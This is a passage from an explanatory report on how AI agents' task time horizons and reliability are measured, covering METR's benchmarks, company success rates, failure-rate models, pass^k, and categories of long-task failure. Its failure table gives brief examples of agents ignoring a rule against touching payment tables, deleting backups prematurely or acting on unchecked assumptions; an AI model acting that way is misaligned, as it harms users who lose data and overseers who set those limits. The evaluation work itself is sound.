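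Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the main source of METR's suite, have public solutions. METR used only some of HCAST, so Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families in the first suite. Eleven of those 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were public but whose solutions were not.

METR had disclosed the 34% itself, and it repaired some tasks in January 2026. But the tasks added in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) all came from HCAST too, and the note on limits doesn't cover memorised solutions. The argument from the trend is less convincing here, because newer models may have memorised more of the answers than older ones, which would make progress look faster than it was.

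In one of the judgement tasks in its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR still rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar apparently doesn't require an evaluation to be useful to METR. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

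These results don't give a time horizon. A verdict such as "borderline" depends on what one organisation's staff want, and they can grade far fewer attempts in an hour than automatic tests can. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The update therefore shows that agents are weaker at judgement than at checkable work, but doesn't measure the gap in hours.

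### Whom METR timed

A time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. Witkin criticizes the sample of 140 engineers who attempted the HCAST tasks as small and biased. METR's employees recruited them mainly through their professional contacts, and most tasks in the first suite had about three successful attempts.

METR describes its sample as skilled professionals and doesn't claim that they represent the profession. It says the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. It thinks different conventions for calculating human times could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, and that consistency matters most. METR also found that random errors in human times had little effect on the trend, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000. This test addresses the small number of people per task better than it addresses the biased recruitment.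 However, if the contacts METR recruited were faster by the same factor on every task, the growth rate would be unchanged.

Witkin's last complaint is that the engineers were paid $50 to $100 an hour and so earned more by working slowly, which would inflate the human times and therefore the time horizons. But METR also paid bonuses. Anyone who finished a task successfully received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person received the full rate multiplied by the same average. On a task that took people four hours on average, an engineer paid $60 an hour would earn $60 by working an extra hour but could lose the $240 speed bonus.

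*Where's my ten minute AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an opposite effect, in which the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR counts only successful attempts, so the slowest people may be missing from its averages. It leaves out the failures because many had causes that don't apply to AI models. Neither Witkin nor METR has measured which of the two incentives is stronger.

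### How agents do on their own developers' work

AI companies can observe how agents do on the jobs that employees actually give them, which METR can't. The first detailed figures appeared in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether tasks from its researchers had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would take. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

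OpenAI's *Research acceleration* counts tasks that agents finished on their own, and its November update used changed methods. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by kind of work: 79% for monitoring the training of a model, 35% for launching it, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

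Google published a similar chart in October when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though only for a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam combines the two companies' data and concludes that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He finds that the horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

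Multiplying back gives projected horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. METR didn't measure either horizon. Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's general ability in one score, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview early in 2026. Compared with four hours, the gaps are 15 and 27 times, although models had improved by October.

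### Checking the 16 minutes

Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. OpenAI's own numbers allow a rough check of how much this adjustment matters. If the typical length is 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, or about one doubling apart, the October success rates of 46% and 35% fit METR's formula with a slope of about 0.46 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is three doublings shorter, or about 16 minutes.

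The 16-minute estimate matches Naam's figure without any adjustment, but the agreement is partly luck. A two-parameter curve can always fit two points exactly, and 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks that produced those points. With the slope fixed at METR's usual 0.6, the same data give an estimate of about half an hour.

If one request in ten was impossible for anyone, agents would have finished 51% and 39% of the feasible tasks, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If one in five was impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes. Naam says that the adjustments don't change the overall conclusions much, and this calculation supports that, since even 44 minutes is far below nine hours. The adjustments do affect the comparison between companies, because Naam describes them only for OpenAI. They may explain some of the difference between 16 minutes and nine minutes.

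The same method gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes for March, so the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling time of about five months, compared with METR's 3.6. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's observation that it grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart. But the 80% horizon would also grow slowly if a fixed share of requests were impossible or misgraded, because better agents would still fail those.

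METR's note gives an extreme example of this problem. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect. If the group of two-to-four-hour tasks includes some that really take ten minutes and others that take two days, the groups become more alike and the curve gets flatter, which shortens the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

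### What could explain the gap

Experience is probably the largest single factor. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster. OpenAI estimated how long "a human" would take, without specifying that person's experience. If it meant one of its own researchers, a job it rates at 16 minutes could take METR's newcomer up to 160 minutes. That tenfold difference would shrink the gaps of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4, but if experts are only three times faster, the gaps would still be about 11 and 14.

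The effect of unclear requests is harder to measure. A researcher who asks an agent to find out why last night's training run looks odd may not know what a good answer would be. A human colleague would ask questions or remember last week's meeting. METR's tasks give the agent everything it needs in writing, and none involve talking with a person. OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents finished unaided, so a task that needed one correction doesn't count as a success. If people still stepped in during more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, as in the earlier data, then agents and people together would have finished more than 70% of them, compared with 35% unaided. This is a guess because the methods changed, but it suggests that the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined.

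Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. Suppose they gave agents equal numbers of monitoring jobs, with a 79% success rate, and coding jobs for finished models, with a 25% success rate. The overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the jobs, the overall rate would rise to 65.5% with no change in the agents. Researchers might just as easily give better agents harder work, which would hide progress.

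METR also selects its tasks, mostly building ones that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. Every task has to suit automatic grading. Naam argues that this selection favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones found in real work, and METR acknowledges that its tasks may be biased in this way.

Together, these factors could account for most of a 33-fold gap, but only if experience contributes close to the full factor of ten, which the data don't show. The direction of the gap is better supported. OpenAI reported that agents did worse on jobs from its staff than on METR's tasks of similar length, and METR found that agents also did worse when it made tasks messier or graded them as a whole. A horizon from METR's suite is closer to an upper limit on the length of job an agent can take over in a software company than to a typical value. For other kinds of work, it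 may not even be an upper limit.

### Stating a horizon for clinical work

METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that its benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Evaluators would have to measure clinical work directly. They can't estimate a clinical horizon by scaling down a software one, because the cross-domain study found differences between domains ranging from almost none to a factor of 100.

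To measure a time horizon for clinical work, researchers would first have to time clinicians on a defined set of jobs, counting only the time spent working on each one. Using the length of a patient's stay would be a mistake, just as it would be to use a video's length as the time needed to answer a question about it. Researchers would also have to report whose time they used, because a doctor on her first shift in a hospital spends longer finding things than one who has worked there for years. That difference could change the horizon as much as anything the agent does.

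Longer clinical jobs may not be harder for agents. Watching a stable patient for four hours may add little difficulty over watching for two, while choosing a drug dose for someone with failing kidneys takes a few minutes and can go badly wrong. Evaluators could use METR's own test, which checks whether success falls clearly each time the time a task takes a human doubles. If it doesn't, METR advises reporting a plain percentage. On a ward, that might be the share of patients who received every required treatment on time.

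The test cases would need most of what METR's tasks leave out, including a patient who gets worse while nobody acts, nurses and other doctors who act on their own, and some single mistakes that can't be undone. Evaluators would have to include vague requests as often as they occur in practice and have clinicians grade the whole course of care. They would also have to decide how the agent reads the patient's record. An agent that receives the record as text may do much better than one that has to click through a hospital's software, where the gap in visual computer use would matter.

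Medical use would require success rates far above 50%, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Four bands covering tasks of 5 to 80 minutes would require 1,200 tasks. Timing three successful attempts by clinicians at each task would take roughly 1,600 hours, less than the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind METR's first suite. Scoring the tasks correctly would be harder than timing them. METR says the share of broken or wrongly scored tasks must be far below 1%, which here means far fewer than 12 of the 1,200. If experienced doctors disagree about the right treatment in more cases than that, the 99% horizon can't be measured, however good the agent is.

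## How reliability falls over many steps and many runs

A success rate of 99% is hard to measure on long tasks, and it is also hard for an agent to reach, because a long task offers many chances to fail. Imagine a task with *n* steps, each of which the agent gets right with the same probability *p*, its per-step accuracy. The steps are independent and the agent can't repair a mistake, so one error ruins the task. The agent then succeeds only if it gets every step right:

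$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

An agent with a per-step accuracy of 99% finishes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. To find the longest task it can do at a chosen success rate *s*, set the formula equal to *s* and take logarithms:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
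| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting an agent's error rate to a tenth lets it do tasks about ten times as long but may barely raise its exam scores. On 200 separate questions, an agent that is right 99% of the time misses two on average, and one that is right 99.9% of the time usually misses none. If the 200 questions were steps in one task, the 99% agent would finish it 13% of the time and the 99.9% agent 82%.

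Requiring higher reliability also shortens the tasks an agent can complete. The agent that has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps can manage only 10 if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, and in some experiments per-step accuracy itself falls as a run goes on. The most important assumption, though, is that the agent never corrects its mistakes.

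### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. Suppose it repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before they do damage. A step then ruins the task only if the agent gets it wrong and fails to repair the mistake, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

An agent with 99% per-step accuracy that repairs none of its mistakes has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If it catches and repairs half of them, it has an even chance at 138 steps. If it repairs nine in ten, it has an even chance at 693 steps, the same as if its per-step accuracy had risen to 99.9%. Its success rate on a 100-step task is 37% with no repairs, 61% if it repairs half its mistakes, and 90% if it repairs nine in ten.

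Those figures assume that checking never does harm, but an agent can break a correct step by trying to fix it. If it catches nine mistakes in ten but breaks one correct step in 200, the 693 steps fall to 116. If it breaks one correct step in 100, the number falls to 63, which is worse than not checking at all.

Some steps can't be undone, such as giving an antibiotic to a patient who is allergic to it. If one step in 20 is irreversible and the agent still catches nine in ten of its mistakes on the other steps, it has a 50% chance of completing a 478-step task, and about a third of its failures come from the irreversible steps.

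The value of *r* probably also depends on the kind of mistake. The agent in the company chat didn't respond to either of the two results that showed its mistake. A model that misunderstands a situation when it acts may well misunderstand it the same way when it checks.

### A constant failure rate

Steps are hard to count, so the philosopher Toby Ord used human task time instead in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that a person would need for the task. Radioactive atoms likewise have the same chance of decaying each minute, however long they have lasted. On this view, an agent has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon.

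If the risk of failure is the same for each hour of work, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by doing a day's work twice. The way the task is divided doesn't matter, because an hour of work carries the same risk whether it is treated as one piece or six ten-minute pieces.

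The formula for converting between success rates is the one for steps in another form. If *T* with a subscript is the horizon at that success rate, then

$$\frac{T_s}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, which gives 8.7 hours at 80%, 4.1 hours at 90% and about 23 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is a little over two minutes.

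Ord also calculated how much longer a user who needs 99% reliability has to wait. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. It therefore reaches any given task length roughly four years later at the seven-month doubling time of METR's first paper, or about 22 months later at the newer doubling time of 3.6 months.

If it is, the cause might be that long tasks consist of consecutive subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord suggested this and asked for a proper statistical test. He had fitted the curve to six agents in METR's data and found that it did about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

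### Checking it against METR's horizons

Ord had one published pair of horizons to compare, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 and 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25 where his model predicts 0.32, which he considered close enough given the noise. METR has since published many more pairs. These come from the enlarged suite on which METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon published | Published ratio |
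|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 19 min | 10 min | 0.17 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 39 min | 24 min | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 69 min | 32 min | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 103 min | 42 min | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 231 min | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 113 min | 90 min | 0.26 |

Every published pair on this suite has a ratio below 0.32, and a typical ratio is about 0.16. Any single ratio is very noisy. For example, Lee gave an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and dividing 70 minutes by its ends gives ratios of 0.23 and 0.02. But noise in individual models alone would have pushed some ratios above 0.32, and none are that high.

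Another weakness of the pairs as evidence is that, as METR warns, the 80% horizons aren't independent measurements. Both horizons in a pair come from one fitted curve with two adjustable numbers. An agent that starts to succeed on some very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon just because the curve has become flatter.

Success rates on groups of tasks avoid this problem. In OpenAI's October figures, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. If the failure rate were constant, they would succeed on 21% (46% squared) of tasks twice as long, but they succeeded on 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5% from a success rate of 23%, but the actual rate was 13%.

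### Failure rates that fall with length

Hamilton (2026) went back to METR's data and fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change with the length of the task. It is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. In terms of the 50% horizon *h*, it is

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant and the model is the same as Ord's. When *k* is above 1, the failure rate rises over time, as with parts that wear out. When *k* is below 1, it falls over time, as with products whose defects mostly show up in the first weeks.

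Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had far lower failure rates overall, but their *k* showed no clear trend.

Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because *k* was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He puts the typical *k* at about 0.6, which predicts an 80% horizon 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon, close to METR's typical ratio.

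The choice between Hamilton's curve and METR's own is harder. Of 14 language models, seven fitted the Weibull curve better and seven the logistic. The two curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, and they separate where there is little data. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the three models give:

| | Constant failure rate | Logistic, *b* = 0.6 | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
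|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Success on tasks of 108 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% |

With these round numbers, including METR's average slope of 0.6, the logistic and Weibull estimates of the 99% horizon differ about sixfold. In Hamilton's actual fits, Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks. The 23-minute figure therefore comes from a model that its author no longer believes, and the true number could be much lower.

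Hamilton interprets the falling rate to mean that agents get more reliable as they go, perhaps because a run that gets past the first obstacles has taken the right approach. The data can't establish this because METR's scores show whether each run succeeded on a task of a given length, but not when a failed run went wrong.

Ord had pointed out another explanation in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 58% at two hours, 45% at four hours and 36% at eight hours. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, the eight-hour figure would be 45% squared, or 20%. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although the agent never becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on. Nearly all the eight-hour successes come from the easier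 tasks.

The same could explain the low *k* for people. In METR's first paper, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks that took 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would have predicted 6%. METR pooled people of different skill, and Ord notes that a mixture of strong and weak performers would produce the same slow decline even if each person failed at a constant rate. People may also be better than agents at fixing their mistakes.

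### Tasks of the same length differ

Human task time, which this report has so far treated as a measure of risk, is a poor one for part of the range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's horizons for 26 models on 228 tasks by fitting a flexible curve, or spline, instead of assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of human time. METR had itself recommended a spline but thought it impractical with so few tasks. In his fit, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Elsewhere, the curve is close to METR's straight line.

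With a constant failure rate, an agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed at 98% of two-minute tasks and 71% of half-hour tasks, but on Fithian's curve the two success rates should be nearly the same. His estimates also predicted results better than METR's when he tested both on data held back from the fit.

Fithian concludes that raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch also matters for strict standards, because if an agent's success rate crosses 80% there, a slight improvement could move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

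Tasks of similar length also differ in difficulty. In METR's results for tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always passed a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks had been equally hard, with a 50% chance of success on each run, six runs of each would have produced mixed results on about 97% of them. GPT-5 would have passed all six runs on one task in 64 and failed all six on another one in 64.

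Some of the difference comes from knowledge. An agent that doesn't know the published attack on MD5 will fail that task every time, however carefully it works. Other tasks may depend on a tool the agent handles badly or contain a trap it always falls into. Accidental slips, the kind that *p^n* describes, can explain only the third of tasks with mixed results.

Six runs are too few to show that an agent always succeeds on a task. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass all six more than half the time. The third of tasks on which GPT-5 never failed probably includes some where it would fail one run in ten or twenty.

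### Marcus's objection to the 50% threshold

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, objects to the alarm after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. Marcus argues that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart with a success threshold of only 50% doesn't address it. Some forecasters had said the model had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all its tasks. Marcus replied that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and more at 95%. No data exist at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether the trend holds there.

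He is right about the gap between the model's 50% horizon, which was at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon, which was about three. His doubt about the trend has less support at 80%. The 80% horizon grew from 10 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 186 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, doubling about every 3.3 months. The 50% horizon doubled every 3.5 months or faster over the same period.

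METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more short tasks. Very short tasks are also harder to design and to time people on, and the result would depend heavily on technical choices. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

That expectation is reasonable but not well tested. The horizons at every success rate come from the same METR curve, so if its slope stays the same from one model to the next, they must all grow together. In that case, agreement between the 50% and 80% horizons is little evidence of how the 99% horizon changes, because errors at that level might come from random slips that better models don't remove.

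Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours and an agent succeeds at it half the time. If the person can reliably check the result in one hour, and does the job from scratch when it's wrong, they spend five hours on average and save three. If checking takes five hours, they spend nine on average, one more than if they hadn't used the agent. METR accepts that for tasks where failure is serious and checking is difficult, an agent may need a success rate above 98% to be worth using.

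### Succeeding every time

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the usual measure of this. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, can use tools to read and change a shop's or an airline's database, and must follow a written policy. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and asks how much the return and the exchange would each save her. The shop's rules allow either the return or the exchange, but not both. A program checks that the agent told her both amounts and that the database shows the return and no other change.

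The customer's wording varies from run to run but the right outcome doesn't, so testers can repeat the task and see whether the agent copes each time. Yao and colleagues defined pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

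This is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.54. Squaring the success rate of 6/8 would give 0.56. The difference is small here, but raising the success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^*k* on average, and the bias grows when *k* is large and the runs are few.

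Researchers who test code generation had long used a similar-looking measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. In the same example, only one of the 28 pairs consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 0.96. Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who can run ten versions of a function through automatic tests and keep one that works. It doesn't suit the shop, because Mei Davis gets only one conversation and the shop has no test to identify the good ones.

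Two agents with the same average can be at opposite extremes. In an invented example, a specialist always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while a coin-flipper has a 50% chance on every task:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 0.004 | 0.996 |

GPT-5 was closer to the specialist. If its success rates on the mixed third of tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its pass^8 on tasks near its horizon would be about 0.37.

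Pass^k measures reliability over repeated attempts at the same task, not over a series of different tasks. If a company gives either agent eight different tasks drawn at random from a large collection, the agent will complete all eight only 0.4% of the time. The specialist's advantage is that it fails on the same tasks each time, so the company can learn which ones to keep for people. The company can't do this with the coin-flipper because its failures are random.

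In 2024, the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of runs on the 115 shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks but erratic on many others. It did worse on tasks that required more changes to the database, as we would expect if errors add up over steps. For example, one customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, but the agent stopped after checking one.

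The test itself has faults. An agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy, but the run still passes because the database ends up the same as if the agent had asked. Researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some inconsistency may also come from the simulated customer, who sometimes approves a product without checking whether it is the right one.

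Researchers still use pass^k, along with corrected versions of the tasks. *CAST* (2026), which trains agents to use tools more reliably, applies it to the original test and to a version with more varied customers, including patients of a telehealth service. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate to separate inconsistency from low average success. For eight runs, this ratio is 1 for the specialist and 0.008 for the coin-flipper. It would have been about 0.4 for GPT-4o in 2024.

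### What 300 clean runs prove

Even a long series of successes can't rule out a low failure rate. An agent that fails one time in 100 has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 runs without a failure. So if testers see 300 successes in a row, they can be about 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, this upper limit is three divided by the number of runs. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs with no failures. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit from 1% to 1.6%.

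The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Three hundred runs of one task give a limit for that task alone. Running 50 different tasks six times each also gives 300 runs, but GPT-5's results suggest that many of the repetitions add little information. If the agent always succeeded or always failed at any given task, the repetitions would add nothing, and the 50 tasks would give a limit of nearly 6% on the share of tasks that the agent fails. The 300 tasks per band that METR wants for a 99% horizon would likewise have to be highly diverse, or testers could easily miss the type of task that the agent fails.

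### Have newer agents become more consistent?

In the broadest attempt to measure this, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* that earlier researchers had verified, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested each model with reworded instructions, broken tools and rearranged data, and asked it to state how confident it was in its result.

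From these runs they calculated 12 measures and averaged several of them into an overall reliability score. Over the two years, the score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Models had become better at judging how likely they were to be right. They mostly handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the same request was worded differently. From run to run, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

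These findings seem to conflict with the 80% horizons, which grew more than eighteenfold in 14 months. Part of the explanation is that Rabanser and colleagues deliberately designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *q* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is

$$(2q - 1)^2$$

averaged over tasks. This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails. An agent that improves from 20% to 80% on every task has a consistency of 0.36 before and after, although its pass^8 rises from almost nothing to 0.17. A flat score for consistency is therefore compatible with a large increase in the number of tasks an agent can do dependably. (With only five runs, even a coin-flipper would average 0.2 instead of 0, because chance produces many uneven sets of five.)

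Still, consistency was low for all 15 models. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work before anything happens, but unacceptable when its output is the final action. Their evidence is limited to two tests, with one harness for each. They also set the models to vary their wording as little as possible where the developer allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

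## How agents lose track of a long task

The formula *p^n* assumes that an agent is as accurate at step 100 as at step 1, but accuracy can fall during a run. An agent may repeat the pattern of its own earlier mistakes, or build on a guess it made before it had all the facts. It may ignore a rule that is still in its context window, or lose a detail when the harness shortens the record. These failures can look alike to an observer, but they need different fixes. For example, repeating a rule may help an agent that overlooked it, but won't correct a wrong number in the agent's notes.

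### Seven kinds of failure

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted failed runs into seven categories. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so an agent's failed attempts don't make the task longer. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions.

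| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses a change in its surroundings or a failed action | Someone renames a database's columns, and it keeps writing queries with the old names |
| Instruction | It misreads the request or fills a gap in it | Asked for lost customers, it lists everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, which isn't the company's definition |
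| False assumption | It takes something for granted | It decides which files belong to the user without checking who owns them |
| Planning | It chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order | It deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | It ignores an instruction that is still in its context window | Told never to touch the payments tables, it later proposes deleting one of their indexes |
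| History error accumulation | It builds on an earlier mistake | It leaves deleted records in an early table and bases every later analysis on that table |
| Memory limitation | Information has dropped out of its context window | While scrolling through a long list of contributors, it loses the figures it read earlier |

In catastrophic forgetting, despite the name, the model fails to use information that is still in its context window, such as the rule about the payments tables. A larger context window would help the agent that lost its figures while scrolling, but not the one that ignored the rule. A run can also belong to several categories, for example if an agent overlooks a constraint, makes a bad plan as a result and then builds on it.

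Wang, Bai and colleagues labeled failures at scale with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work against written criteria. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On 40 failed runs, kappa was 0.61 between two human experts and 0.84 between the judge and one human. The judge may therefore reproduce one person's way of classifying failures, which would differ from another expert's.

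Environment, instruction, planning and accumulated errors made up 72.5% of the failures. False assumptions, forgetting and memory limits together made up the other 27.5%, so memory can't have been the main problem in these runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude, however, that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer.

Success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which was much shorter for websites and robots than for operating systems and databases. Some of that fall would happen even if the agent never lost track of anything, because the recommended way to lengthen website and robot tasks is to join several independent ones, which lowers the chance of completing them all. METR's rule against tasks that anyone could split would probably exclude many of these combined tasks. The two models in the main comparison, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from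 2025.

### Earlier errors that invite more errors

Researchers can rarely tell from the log of a failed run whether the agent planned badly or carried out a good plan badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only in execution. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and states the new total. If the user names *apple* (12), *chair* (−40) and *river* (65) in turn, the correct totals are 12, −28 and 37.

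A turn counts as correct if the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the model wrongly says −18 after *chair* and then says 47 after *river*, only the first turn counts as a mistake. Because earlier mistakes don't lower later scores, a fall in per-step accuracy means the model has become worse at looking up and adding.

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which range from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). They told the models to answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If a model were 99% accurate on every turn, its chance would not drop below 50% until turn 69. Larger models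 lasted many more turns than smaller ones. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task required, so the larger models' advantage must have come from something else.

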